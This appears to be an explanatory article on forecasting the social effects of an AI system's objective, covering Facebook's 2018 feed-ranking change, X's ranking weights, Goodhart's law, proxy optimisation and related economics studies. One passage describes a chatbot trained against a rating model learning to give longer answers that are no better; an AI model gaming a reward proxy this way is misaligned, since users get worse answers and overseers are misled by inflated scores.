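# Predicting the social effects of an AI system's objective before release

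## What is being predicted, and for whom

People who build AI systems usually train or tune them to raise some number. The number may be watch time for a video site, users' approval ratings of answers for a chatbot, or profit for a shop's pricing program. Before such a system goes into full use, economists and other social scientists try to predict how raising the number will affect the people directly exposed to the system and the society they live in. They take most of their methods from the study of taxes, medicines and job-training schemes. Most of the evidence comes from recommender systems, the programs that choose and order what people see on social media, news sites and online shops, partly because their operators adjust them so often.

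### A change to Facebook's feed

In January 2018 Facebook announced a change to how it ranks posts in each user's News Feed, the central feature of the site. The new ranking would favour posts that got friends and relatives talking over videos and articles from publishers. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he wanted to strengthen people's bonds and improve their well-being. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation of internal documents, found another motive. Likes, comments and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

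A month before the change, an analyst at the company would have to predict how the new ranking would affect the people who use Facebook and the countries they live in.

The analyst would start from the *objective*, which is the measurable quantity or weighted mix of quantities that a company trains or tunes its system to increase. Facebook's new objective, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), was a points system. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or message earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

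Points for comments are a *proxy* for "stronger bonds", a measurable quantity that stands in for an outcome people care about but cannot easily measure. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* describes how early news recommenders treated a click on a headline as a sign that the reader valued the article. Clickbait attracts clicks even when readers don't value the article. Comments are also an imperfect proxy, and optimizing hard for a proxy can damage the outcome it stands for. One BuzzFeed post about things white people are guilty of saying drew 16,000 comments on Facebook, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race.

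An objective affects people only through a *policy*, the rule a system uses to choose what to do or show in each situation. In a social media feed, the policy sets the order in which a given viewer sees the candidate posts. Two policies with the same objective can still treat people differently, for example because one limits how many posts in a row can come from the same author.

Facebook published parts of an *ex ante analysis*, an estimate of a system's effects made before its full release (some laws now require one). Zuckerberg wrote that he expected people to spend less time on the site but get more value from that time. Mosseri, then head of News Feed, warned businesses and publishers in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that their reach and traffic might drop, especially if people seldom reacted to their posts. Time spent did fall, as did many publishers' traffic. Neither predicted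 how publishers and political parties would try to regain their reach.

### How a ranking objective is built

A feed of this kind works in two steps. A machine-learning model predicts, for one viewer and one post, the probability of each action the viewer might take. The system then multiplies every probability by a weight and adds up the results:

V = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

A feed can score each post for a viewer as V = w₁p₁ + … + wₖpₖ, where p₁ might be the probability that the viewer likes the post, w₁ is the weight on likes, and the other terms cover other kinds of action. The post with the highest V goes to the top. Facebook (2021) described News Feed this way. About 500 posts per viewer reached the main scoring stage, and a later stage added rules about variety. X (2026) gives the same sum for its For You feed, with negative weights on actions that signal annoyance, such as blocking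 an author or reporting a post.

Suppose a feed uses Facebook's point values of 1 for likes and 5 for plain reshares as its weights, and also gives comments a weight of 5. The company is considering raising the comment weight to 30. The current comment weight and the probabilities in this table are invented. Each row shows the model's predictions for one post and a single viewer.

| Post | Like | Reshare | Comment | Score, comments at 5 | Score, comments at 30 |
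|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's dog photo | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| Recipe video | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Article on immigration | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 1.70 |

At the old weight, the dog photo ranks first and the immigration article last. At the new weight, the article ranks first by a wide margin, even though the viewer is no more likely than before to comment on it and would much rather "like" the dog photo. The top post changes once the comment weight passes about 8.3. Below that, an engineer could raise the weight without changing which post comes first, which is one reason small trial adjustments can be a poor guide to large ones.

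Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, listed the weights in X's published code that August: 20 for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like. The same code gave a report a weight of −234. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an analysis of the code, explains that the weights multiply the predicted probabilities that one viewer will take each action, not the number of likes or reports a post has already received. The claim that one report cancels 468 likes, which spread after the code was published, is therefore mistaken. Reports are so rare that they need a huge weight to matter at all. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of a report lowers a post's score by about as much as a 5% chance of a like raises it.

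Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023) report in *Choosing the Right Weights* that employees typically set these weights by hand, using user surveys, their own judgement and A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users. The weights also change a great deal. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, tracked X's weight on a predicted "not interested" from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 after four changes in the following months. X has also made a change much like the one in the table, raising the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts between people who follow each other. The analyst therefore faces the same question every few weeks, mostly about adjustments that look too small to deserve a study.

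### Compared with what?

Take one Facebook user, call her Ana, and one outcome, her answer on a ten-point scale when someone asks how satisfied she is with her life. Write Y(1) for the answer she would give six months after the change if her feed used the new weights. Write Y(0) for the answer she would give on the same day if Facebook had kept the old ones. Statisticians call these her potential outcomes. The *individual effect* of the change on Ana is the difference between them:

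Y(1) − Y(0)

Nobody can observe both Y(0) and Y(1) for Ana. If Facebook switches her feed, Y(0) never happens, and more data about her can't reveal what it would have been. Every method in this field is a way to credibly estimate the missing value, which before release is usually Y(1).

Earlier traffic is the most tempting baseline for estimating the effect of the new ranking. According to figures that Hagey and Horwitz took from the data firm Comscore, Breitbart's traffic fell by 46% in the first half of 2018 compared with the six months before, while ABC News's fell by 12%. Treating those drops as effects of the new ranking assumes that traffic would otherwise have held steady, which is a lot to assume when likes and comments on Facebook had been falling for a year.

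The analyst also has to decide what the 0 in Y(0) means. It could be the old weights, a chronological feed, or life without Facebook, and each choice gives a different effect. Even with only two options, the effect of switching can depend on which one people start with. In a 2023 field experiment summarised by Nature Asia, Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Switching the algorithm on made people use X more, moved their policy priorities in a conservative direction and led them to follow more conservative activists. Switching it off for people who already had it hardly changed their views or whom they followed, presumably because the accounts they had picked up stayed in their feeds. An analyst therefore could not have predicted the effect of switching the algorithm off by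 reversing the sign of the effect of switching it on.

Since individual effects are out of reach, most studies aim for the *average effect*, the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over a population. In symbols:

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

Averages are popular because the two terms on the right-hand side, the mean outcome with the system and the mean outcome without it, can come from different groups of people, as long as the groups are alike to begin with.

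An average effect can hide large differences between people. If ten people each gain one point of life satisfaction, the average effect is 1. It is also 1 if nine people gain two points and the tenth loses eight. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread around the average, is 0 in the first group and 3 in the second. Many people would approve the first change but object to the second.

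The spread of effects across people is also much harder to learn than the average effect. Suppose half the people on the old feed answer 4 and half answer 6, and a matching group on the new feed answers in the same proportions. The change may have done nothing, or it may have raised every 4 to a 6 and lowered every 6 to a 4. Even a perfect experiment can't distinguish these cases, because we see each person's answer on only one feed. Separate averages for groups such as teenagers or heavy users rule out some possibilities but not all.

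So far this section has considered Ana alone. The *aggregate effect* is the difference that full deployment makes to a population, including effects that pass from one person to another. The right comparison is between a country where everyone has the new weights and the same country where everyone has the old ones. In Poland, one party's social media team told Facebook's researchers that the ranking change had led it to shift its posts from half negative to 80% negative. That shift could also affect Poles who had never opened Facebook. A test on 1% of users would probably have missed this, since no party rewrites its message for 1% of its audience. Researchers use the term *interference* for cases where one person's outcome depends on which version of a system other people receive.

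Interference also weakens a method from the engineering standard IEEE 7010, as described by Partnership on AI. An evaluator measures users' well-being before and after a product change, then subtracts the change in non-users' well-being over the same period. This removes the effects of other events that touched everybody, but it also removes any harm or benefit that the product passed on to non-users. The method also assumes that people who avoid a product are a fair comparison for people who chose it.

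### Questions that sound similar

Most testing of AI systems before release checks whether the system does its task well. For a feed, such a capability test would measure how accurately the model predicts comments. Facebook's new ranking would probably have passed, since tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users. The system caused trouble while achieving the goal its owners had set, and predicting comments more accurately might well have made the trouble worse.

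Even complete knowledge of how a system works does not settle what its social effects will be. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, argued this in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute), after Twitter (now X) released its ranking code in 2023. The code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but that isn't enough to work out how much further those posts travelled, because reach depends on how users react to what they see and how the algorithm then responds to those reactions.

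Studies of misuse examine what a person with bad intentions could do with a system. American intelligence officials said that Russia had used Facebook to meddle in the 2016 presidential election, which would be misuse in this sense. The Polish party's behaviour was different, because it had learned what the feed rewarded and supplied more of it, as businesses do when a price goes up. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that they tried to avoid harsh attacks on opponents, but "you use what works". Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president of engineering, said that any optimisation "gets exploited or taken advantage of" and that an integrity team was there to track the cases down. He was treating an ordinary response to incentives as a kind of abuse for specialists to clean up afterwards, but Facebook should have forecast it before changing the weights.

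Forecasts of what AI in general will do to jobs, wages and growth add up the effects of thousands of systems over many years, and they contain no single objective that someone could choose. The analyst at Facebook, by contrast, compares two versions of one product. A forecast that AI will make a country much richer could be correct even if a particular feed made the country's politics nastier.

### What the analyst has to supply

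To evaluate a system's social effects from its weights, an analyst needs a model of what the system will do, a model of how people will respond, and a standard for judging the result.

Companies are best placed to supply the model of the system. Facebook could take last month's posts, score them again with the new weights and see which ones rose. Mosseri needed to know little more to warn publishers than that space in the feed is limited, so more posts from friends must mean fewer from everyone else.

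The response of users and publishers is harder to predict, and Milli and colleagues give a very small model of it. Two producers compete for the attention of one user, who would on reflection value one producer's item more than the other's. The platform ranks the items by a weighted sum of predicted behaviours. Each producer can put effort into inflating a behaviour, for instance with a clickbait title, and some behaviours are harder to inflate than others. In equilibrium, where neither producer can gain by changing strategy, the effort each puts into a behaviour is proportional to that behaviour's weight divided by the difficulty of inflating it. Both producers make the same effort, so their efforts cancel and are wasted, and the user sees the better item first exactly as often as if neither had inflated anything.

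In this model, putting more weight on behaviours that are hard to fake therefore helps producers but does nothing for the user. This result depends on the true value of each item staying fixed whatever the producers do. Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, told Facebook that his staff felt pressure to make bad content or fall behind. Where that happens, the items get worse and users lose too.

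*Welfare* means how well a person's life goes by a stated standard, such as considered preference, reported well-being or willingness to pay. Judgments of Facebook's 2018 feed change depend on which standard an analyst uses. According to one internal memo, people found content from their close connections more meaningful. But when Facebook repeatedly surveyed users that summer, many said the quality of their feeds had declined. The number of daily users, which could also serve as a rough standard, mostly improved.

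The analyst must also say whose welfare counts. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) list users, content producers, platforms and non-users among those with a stake, and warn that what is good for individuals can conflict with what is good for their society. A company that doesn't decide whose welfare counts will still apply some standard, most likely the metric it already tracks. In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a Facebook team working on false and divisive content, proposed removing a boost for posts likely to be reshared in long chains. By her account, Zuckerberg was open to testing the change but would not launch it if it materially reduced "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), a metric Facebook tracked.

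## How maximising a measure can harm what it stands for

Economists studying how to pay people identified the danger of rewarding a proxy long before ranked feeds existed. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over whether schools should pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill basic skills and neglect whatever the tests missed, such as curiosity and creative thinking. Standard theory assumed each worker had a single task, so a bigger reward led to more work on it. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model gave the worker several tasks, so a reward for one could pull effort away from the others.

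Suppose a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which a test measures, and higher-order thinking, which no test measures. If the teacher doesn't mind a risky income, the bonus rate for basic skills that serves the school best is

bonus = B₁ − k × B₂

Here B₁ is the value to the school of a little more effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on thinking. The number k is the effort the teacher takes away from thinking for each unit added to basic skills. With invented values of 3 for B₁ and 4 for B₂, the best bonus is 1 if k is 0.5, well below what basic skills are worth. If k is 1, the best bonus is −1, and the school should pay teachers less when scores rise. k can also be negative, because preparing one kind of lesson may make the other easier. If k is −0.25, the best bonus is 4, which is more than basic skills are worth on their own. So rewarding a proxy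 does harm only if effort on the measured good reduces effort on the unmeasured one.

When two tasks compete for a worker's attention and both matter, the best contract can be a fixed wage with no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom used this to explain why homeowners rarely pay builders a bonus for finishing on time, since such a bonus might make the builder less courteous and less attentive to detail. It also fits the fast-food trade, where franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales, while managers of otherwise similar company-owned stores typically had no bonus tied to sales or profit. A manager on commission could reduce the long-term value of a store that someone else owns.

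A fixed wage works because people do some unmeasured work anyway. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that workers enjoy the job up to a point and, without a bonus, will divide their time as the employer asks. A ranking program optimises nothing beyond its objective, so it promotes anything else only by accident. The nearest software equivalent of a fixed wage is to optimise less hard, or to leave the feed in chronological order.

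### What the objective leaves out

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) treats an AI system's objective as a contract that can't list everything its author wants. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines how much harm the omissions can do. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and is better off when any of them rises, but limited resources stop them all from rising together. The person gives a machine an objective that counts only some of the attributes, and the machine maximises it.

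One example is a simulated recommender system with four attributes that matter: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers have the system maximise only revenue and engagement quality. Total value across the four attributes rises at first, levels off and then drops below its starting point. The same happens whichever two attributes the designers pick.

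In a simple example, a system has 10 units of a resource, such as slots in a feed, to split between two goods in amounts a and b. The true value is √a + √b, so each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before. The proxy is √a alone.

| Units of a | Units of b | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
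| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Moving from an equal split to all-a raises the proxy from 2.24 to 3.16 and lowers true value from 4.47 to 3.16. If a system starts with one unit of a, the proxy and true value rise together until it reaches five, so an early trial would not reveal the later loss. Nearly two thirds of that loss comes from moving the last unit to a.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved two general results. If the system settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level, as b does here. The loss can also be arbitrarily large if pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and if some omitted attribute can fall low enough. Both results concern the limit of endless optimisation. They don't show how soon the damage starts or whether a company would stop before then, which an analyst needs to know when deciding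 on next month's weights.

The example also shows when a proxy is harmless. If a could grow to 10 while b stayed at 5, true value would rise to 5.40, so the harm depends on scarcity. If true value were simply a + b, every split would be worth 10, and leaving b out of the proxy would do no harm. The omitted good may also be minor. If true value were 10√a + √b, moving from an equal split to putting everything into a would raise it from 24.6 to 31.6, within 1% of the best possible. Most objectives leave something out, so the useful question for an analyst is whether the missing good matters much and loses resources as the proxy rises.

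One remedy in the paper is to stop the machine from changing any attribute the objective omits. Gains in the proxy are then real gains, but somebody has to list and protect a large and partly unknown set of attributes. Another is to keep changing the objective so that it always counts the goods to which an extra unit of resource would add the most value. With one unit of a and nine of b, the objective should count a. Once there are five of each, an extra unit would add the same value to either, so the machine should stop. This works only if the machine wastes nothing and moves slowly compared with the people checking it. X's frequent changes to its weights slightly resemble this second remedy, but they protect b only if the people making them check b.

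A company could also add a rule, for example that b must get at least two units. LaCroix and Bengio (2020), in *Learning from Learning Machines*, warn that a system maximising something under explicit rules tends to end up at the edge of what they allow, much as a profit-maximising firm ends up at the edge of the law. They add that the number of rules needed to specify something like "do no harm" may grow exponentially as a system's options multiply. In the small example, b would get exactly two units, but true value would still be 4.24, which recovers more than four fifths of the loss. A crude rule can therefore be worth having if someone can measure b well enough to enforce it.

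### Goodhart's law

This family of problems is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The law is popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of AI agents, lists four mechanisms behind it that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished in 2018.

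*Regressional* Goodhart comes from ordinary noise. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get a decent team, but not the best one, because height predicts skill imperfectly.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds in the normal range breaks down outside it. In the table above, *a* and true value rise together up to five units, then diverge.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated but the proxy doesn't cause the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a chatbot example. Informative answers may tend to be both long and good, so a model trained to predict ratings may learn to score longer answers higher. Training a chatbot to raise that score then produces longer answers that are no better.

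In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone who knows the measure sets out to game it. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating.

These mechanisms need different checks. Existing data can reveal noise, and an experiment that changes the proxy directly can expose a missing causal link. Extremal failures are harder to predict because they occur outside the range of existing data. Gaming usually starts only after people learn what the system rewards.

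The harm that noise in a measure does depends on how large the rare errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), write the measure as the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, a higher score still tends to mean a better item, though by less than the score suggests. If very large errors are common enough, and more common than very good items, the highest scores come mostly from errors, and among those scores the measure and the goal are negatively correlated. A measure can therefore correlate well with the goal across a whole dataset and still mislead about the few items that reach the top of a feed, which are the ones people see. Analysts should check the measure among these top-scoring items and not rely on the overall correlation.

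### Potato chips and salad

Giving people more of what they choose to click on could make them worse off. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates this with a guest who empties a bowl of potato chips at a party. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably be right. Like the host, the platform in the paper's model aims only to make its users happy, but it can observe only how long they stay.

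The model splits each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and counts only the reflective self's preferences as welfare. After each item, there is a probability p that the impulsive self wants another, in which case the user carries on without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. It gains an average value v from each item and gives up W, the value of doing something else. After each item there is a probability q that it still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. For a user who visits at all, the averages per session are:

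items seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the items the user wanted and the second covers the items that came after them. The table uses invented values, with v = 3 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items seen | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Holds real interest for longer | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
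| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.83 | 10 | 5 |
| More moreish still | 0.80 | 0.91 | 15 | 0 |

An A/B test that tracked session length would show the same doubling for the second and third rows, though one change doubled the user's welfare and the other halved it. In the last row the user is only just willing to visit. If the content were any more moreish, the reflective self would stay away altogether, so as moreishness increases, engagement rises steadily to 15 items and then falls to zero. A company that lengthens sessions by making content more moreish therefore sees no sign of the harm in its main metric until users quit.

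Even when extra engagement comes from the impulsive self, welfare may rise for a while before it falls if content becomes more valuable as it becomes more moreish. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. Without the second condition, a platform could lengthen sessions by replacing one short, useful instructional video with a long series.

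To find out which case applies, a platform needs to ask people, for example by surveying users after sessions of different lengths. If reported satisfaction rises with length and then starts to fall, the content is probably valuable but too hard to stop consuming. Comparing the time people want to spend with the time they do spend gives a more direct estimate of p. The platform could use either method in a small trial before full release.

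The model assumes that users can judge fairly accurately whether a visit will be worth it, and that items are much alike. It also leaves out habit. Past use can increase the desire for more, an effect economists estimate separately as digital addiction. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) extends the model to users who try to train the algorithm through their own choices. Its example is someone who plays calm music at work but also likes a distracting singer. The singer's songs lengthen the session, so the platform gains from playing them, and the listener has to work to keep them from being played.

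How moreish real feeds are has to be measured. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, expects them to be very moreish, because quick emotional reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgements, so a system trained on behaviour learns mostly from them. This is plausible for social media but doesn't hold for every recommender. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) summarises a large field experiment in which Donnelly and colleagues found that personalised rankings left consumers substantially better off than a standard bestseller list, though some gained much more than others.

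### Cost in place of illness

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing and more appointments. Places are expensive, so software helps choose who gets them. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a widely used one, which predicted how much a patient's care would cost as a proxy for how much care the patient would need.

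Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put patients above the 97th percentile forward for the programme. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

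The gap came from using cost as the proxy, because Black patients had less access to care and the health system therefore spent less on them than on equally ill White patients. Neither testing how accurately the tool predicted costs nor comparing simple averages would have exposed this. On average, Black patients cost slightly more than White patients ($8,442 a year against $7,540) and had slightly higher scores, but they also had more active illnesses (1.90 against 1.20). Spending per illness was about $4,400 for Black patients and $6,300 for White patients.

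A hospital could have found this bias before using the tool, by scoring last year's patients and comparing how ill patients of each race were at the same score. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) applies a method called AEquity, which compares possible prediction targets, to the same problem. With data from only 1,024 patients, 3% of what was available, the method could detect the bias in the cost target and identify a less biased alternative. Someone still has to suspect the target before running such a test. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* has developers routinely check, at the design stage, whether what they predict is a fair stand-in for patients' needs.

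Past records can show who would get a place in a health programme, but not whether the programme would help them. Health systems assume that the sickest patients benefit most. If that is wrong, illness is also a poor proxy for benefit. Testing the assumption would require a study of the programme itself.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Twitter's own A/B tests found that people spent more time on the site when it ranked posts by predicted engagement than when it showed the newest first. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people also preferred the posts ranked by engagement. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets from each version of each person's feed. Participants then rated the tweets in random order. The researchers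 had preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan.

Tweets picked by the engagement ranking expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the reader's political opponents (0.24). They also left readers feeling worse about those opponents (0.17). Participants said they wanted to see the engagement ranking's tweets slightly more than the chronological feed's overall (0.06), but its political tweets less (0.18). The gap that Kleinberg and colleagues describe between what engages people and what they value seems to have appeared mainly in political tweets, so an analyst who looked only at the overall rating would have approved the ranking.

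Twitter could have run this comparison before launching a new ranking, since it needs only the posts each version would choose and a few hundred willing users. The comparison would have revealed the mismatch on politics, but not how authors would adapt to the new ranking or whether readers' feelings about their political opponents would last beyond the survey. The chronological feed was an imperfect baseline because Twitter's algorithm had already influenced whom people followed. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

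To simulate ranking by what people say they want, Milli and colleagues re-ordered each participant's 20 or so tweets according to the ratings. The new feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement ranking, mostly because it removed tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents stayed about as common, so stated preferences were also an incomplete proxy. When tweets were rated equally, putting the less hostile ones first cut hostile content sharply without showing people more from their own side. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person, half of them chosen for engagement, so a platform with thousands of candidates might do better.

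## Why effects on individuals and on populations differ

Adding up a system's effects on one user at a time will give the wrong total for a country if users affect one another, or if people value something that only a whole group can have, such as variety. Even a correct total can mislead, because large gains and losses may cancel out.

### Costs that fall on other people

An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. *Rethinking Optimization* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2025) applies the idea to objectives, which often leave out effects on third parties. In one hypothetical example, a company gives each employee a time slot at the water cooler. Queues get shorter, but employees no longer meet there by chance, and collaboration suffers.

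Suppose 100 people can use a tool, and each person who uses it gains 2 but makes each of the others lose 0.03. The tool might be an app that writes job applications, where some of the interviews its users win would otherwise have gone to other applicants. If n people use it, each user's net gain is 2 − 0.03(n − 1) and each non-user loses 0.03n.

| Users | Each user | Each non-user | Total for all 100 |
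|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | −0.03 | −0.97 |
| 50 | 0.53 | −1.50 | −48.50 |
| 67 | 0.02 | −2.01 | −64.99 |
| 100 | −0.97 | none left | −97.00 |

Suppose each of 100 people can adopt a tool that raises the user's welfare by 2 points and lowers everyone else's by 0.03. One person adopting alone gains 2, so multiplying that effect by 100 predicts a total gain of 200. But if all 100 adopt, each ends at 2 − 99 × 0.03 = −0.97, and the group loses 97. Nobody has a reason to stop, because a person who gave up the tool while the other 99 kept it would fall from −0.97 to −2.97.

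Even the first adoption leaves the group worse off, since the adopter gains 2 and the others lose 2.97 in total. That loss is hard to notice because each of them loses only 0.03. In a trial that gave the tool to half the group, users would be 2.03 better off than non-users, an instance of the interference described earlier.

In a group of 100 people where each user gains 2, universal adoption makes the group worse off if each user harms every other person by more than 2/99, or about 0.02. That harm is 1% of what a user gains, and few surveys could detect an effect that small on any one person. If each user instead helped every other person by 0.03, everyone would gain 4.97, and adding up only the users' direct gains of 2 would underestimate the benefit. Pricing programs can pose a similar problem because a program that is harmless in a single shop may help keep prices high once competing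 shops also use one.

### What students would pay to be rid of TikTok

In the summer of 2023, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested whether social media works like this (*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, 2024). They asked American college students three questions, and the students' answers had a chance of deciding real payments.

The first question was how much money a student would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. TikTok users wanted $55 on average and Instagram users $47. For the second question, students were to suppose that the researchers had also offered all other participating students at their university money to deactivate. The averages fell to $39 and $37, so part of the value came from having classmates there. For the third, students chose for all participants, including themselves. The average TikTok user would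 pay $24 to have all participating students deactivate, and the average Instagram user would pay $6.

Bursztyn and colleagues call it a *product market trap* when people choose to use a product but would be better off if nobody used it. The harm of being the only one left out is how much worse off a non-user is when everyone else uses the product than when nobody does.

| | Gain from using it while others do | Everyone using it, compared with no one | Being the only one without it, compared with no one using it |
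|---|---|---|---|
| 100-person example | 2 | −0.97 | −2.97 |
| TikTok users | $55 | −$24 | −$79 |
| Instagram users | $47 | −$6 | −$53 |

Answers from students who didn't use the platforms support the same conclusion. They would pay $65 on average to get others off TikTok and $39 to get them off Instagram, though the Instagram figure comes from only 25 people.

Sceptics say that economists often assume network effects without measuring them, which was largely true for social media. Earlier studies typically assumed that a person who stays off a platform is equally well off however many others join. This rules out harm to non-users, so it made the platforms look better than the students' answers suggest. When the researchers put the same questions to users of map apps, the average user placed a large positive value on the apps' existence, so the students weren't simply hostile to technology.

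The third question is the weakest part of the study, because the mass deactivation never took place. The researchers had said they would run it at any university where they recruited two thirds of the students, but their panel covered about 7% of students at the average college. Participants in the Instagram study thought it had about a 45% chance of happening, and those who thought it more likely gave the platform a lower value. Many users also declined to take part. Among Instagram users, 39% of those who declined said they would prefer a world without the platform, compared with 57% of those who agreed. Instagram's average of −$6 could therefore easily change sign in a more typical sample, though TikTok's average of −$24 is less likely to.

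In *Product market traps in social media* (2026), Bursztyn and colleagues also asked users why they stayed on a platform they wanted gone. Fear of missing out was the main reason for 40% of these users on TikTok and 76% on Instagram. A company whose objective is to increase its number of active users counts these people as successes, and it can raise that number by making it more unpleasant not to use the platform. The researchers give the example of the green bubbles that mark texts between iPhones and other phones, which may increase iPhone sales by embarrassing people who don't have one.

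The experiment measured the value of whole platforms, not of changes to a ranking. But a company could adapt the third question by asking users whether they would want everyone to have a planned change.

### Better stories that are more alike

A population can lose variety without anyone harming anyone else. Suppose ten writers each have a different plot that readers would rate 5 out of 10, and a chatbot offers all ten the same plot, which readers would rate 6. If they all accept, each writer produces a better story, but someone who reads all ten stories gets one plot instead of ten.

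Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, ran a similar experiment. They asked 293 people in Britain to write an eight-sentence adventure story for teenagers and young adults. They randomly assigned the writers to work alone, to have the option of requesting one story idea from the language model GPT-4, or to have the option of requesting up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered help. Access to five ideas raised novelty ratings by 8.1% and usefulness ratings, which included how publishable a story seemed, by 9.0%. Writers who had scored low on a creativity test gained most, and those who had scored highest gained little.

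To measure variety, Doshi and Hauser used *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists. They scored each story from 0 to 100 on its similarity to the average of the other stories in its group. Access to one idea raised the score by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. Each increase was roughly a tenth of the range of scores for unaided stories, which spanned only 8.1 points. The raters couldn't have noticed this, because someone who reads six stories may find each of them novel without knowing what the other 287 have in common.

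Other experiments had similar results. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis of 28 studies with 8,214 participants, found that people working with AI performed 0.27 standard deviations better on creative tasks, but the diversity of their ideas fell by 0.86 standard deviations. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared pools of ideas from people with pools from GPT-3 and GPT-4, and found that the AI pools were less varied in all five datasets.

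### Alike in wording or in substance?

Some reports of lost variety have not held up when checked. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) re-examined an earlier study by Liu, which had found that conservatives' comments on a Reddit forum became more alike after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, while liberals' comments on a sister forum changed far less.

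Liu and Shu took 20,000 long comments and cut each one to various lengths. The similarity score was 0.064 higher at 150 words than at ten, eight times the rise the earlier study reported. Conservatives' comments had been getting shorter until 2022, when the shortening stopped, and this looked like a sudden change in similarity. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, they still got 81% of the supposed difference between the two groups.

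This problem mainly affects comparisons over time or between texts of unequal length. Doshi and Hauser compared randomly formed groups whose members each wrote eight sentences. Liu and Shu treat the effect in that experiment as real, and use it to show that a common correction to similarity scores can make a real increase look like a decrease.

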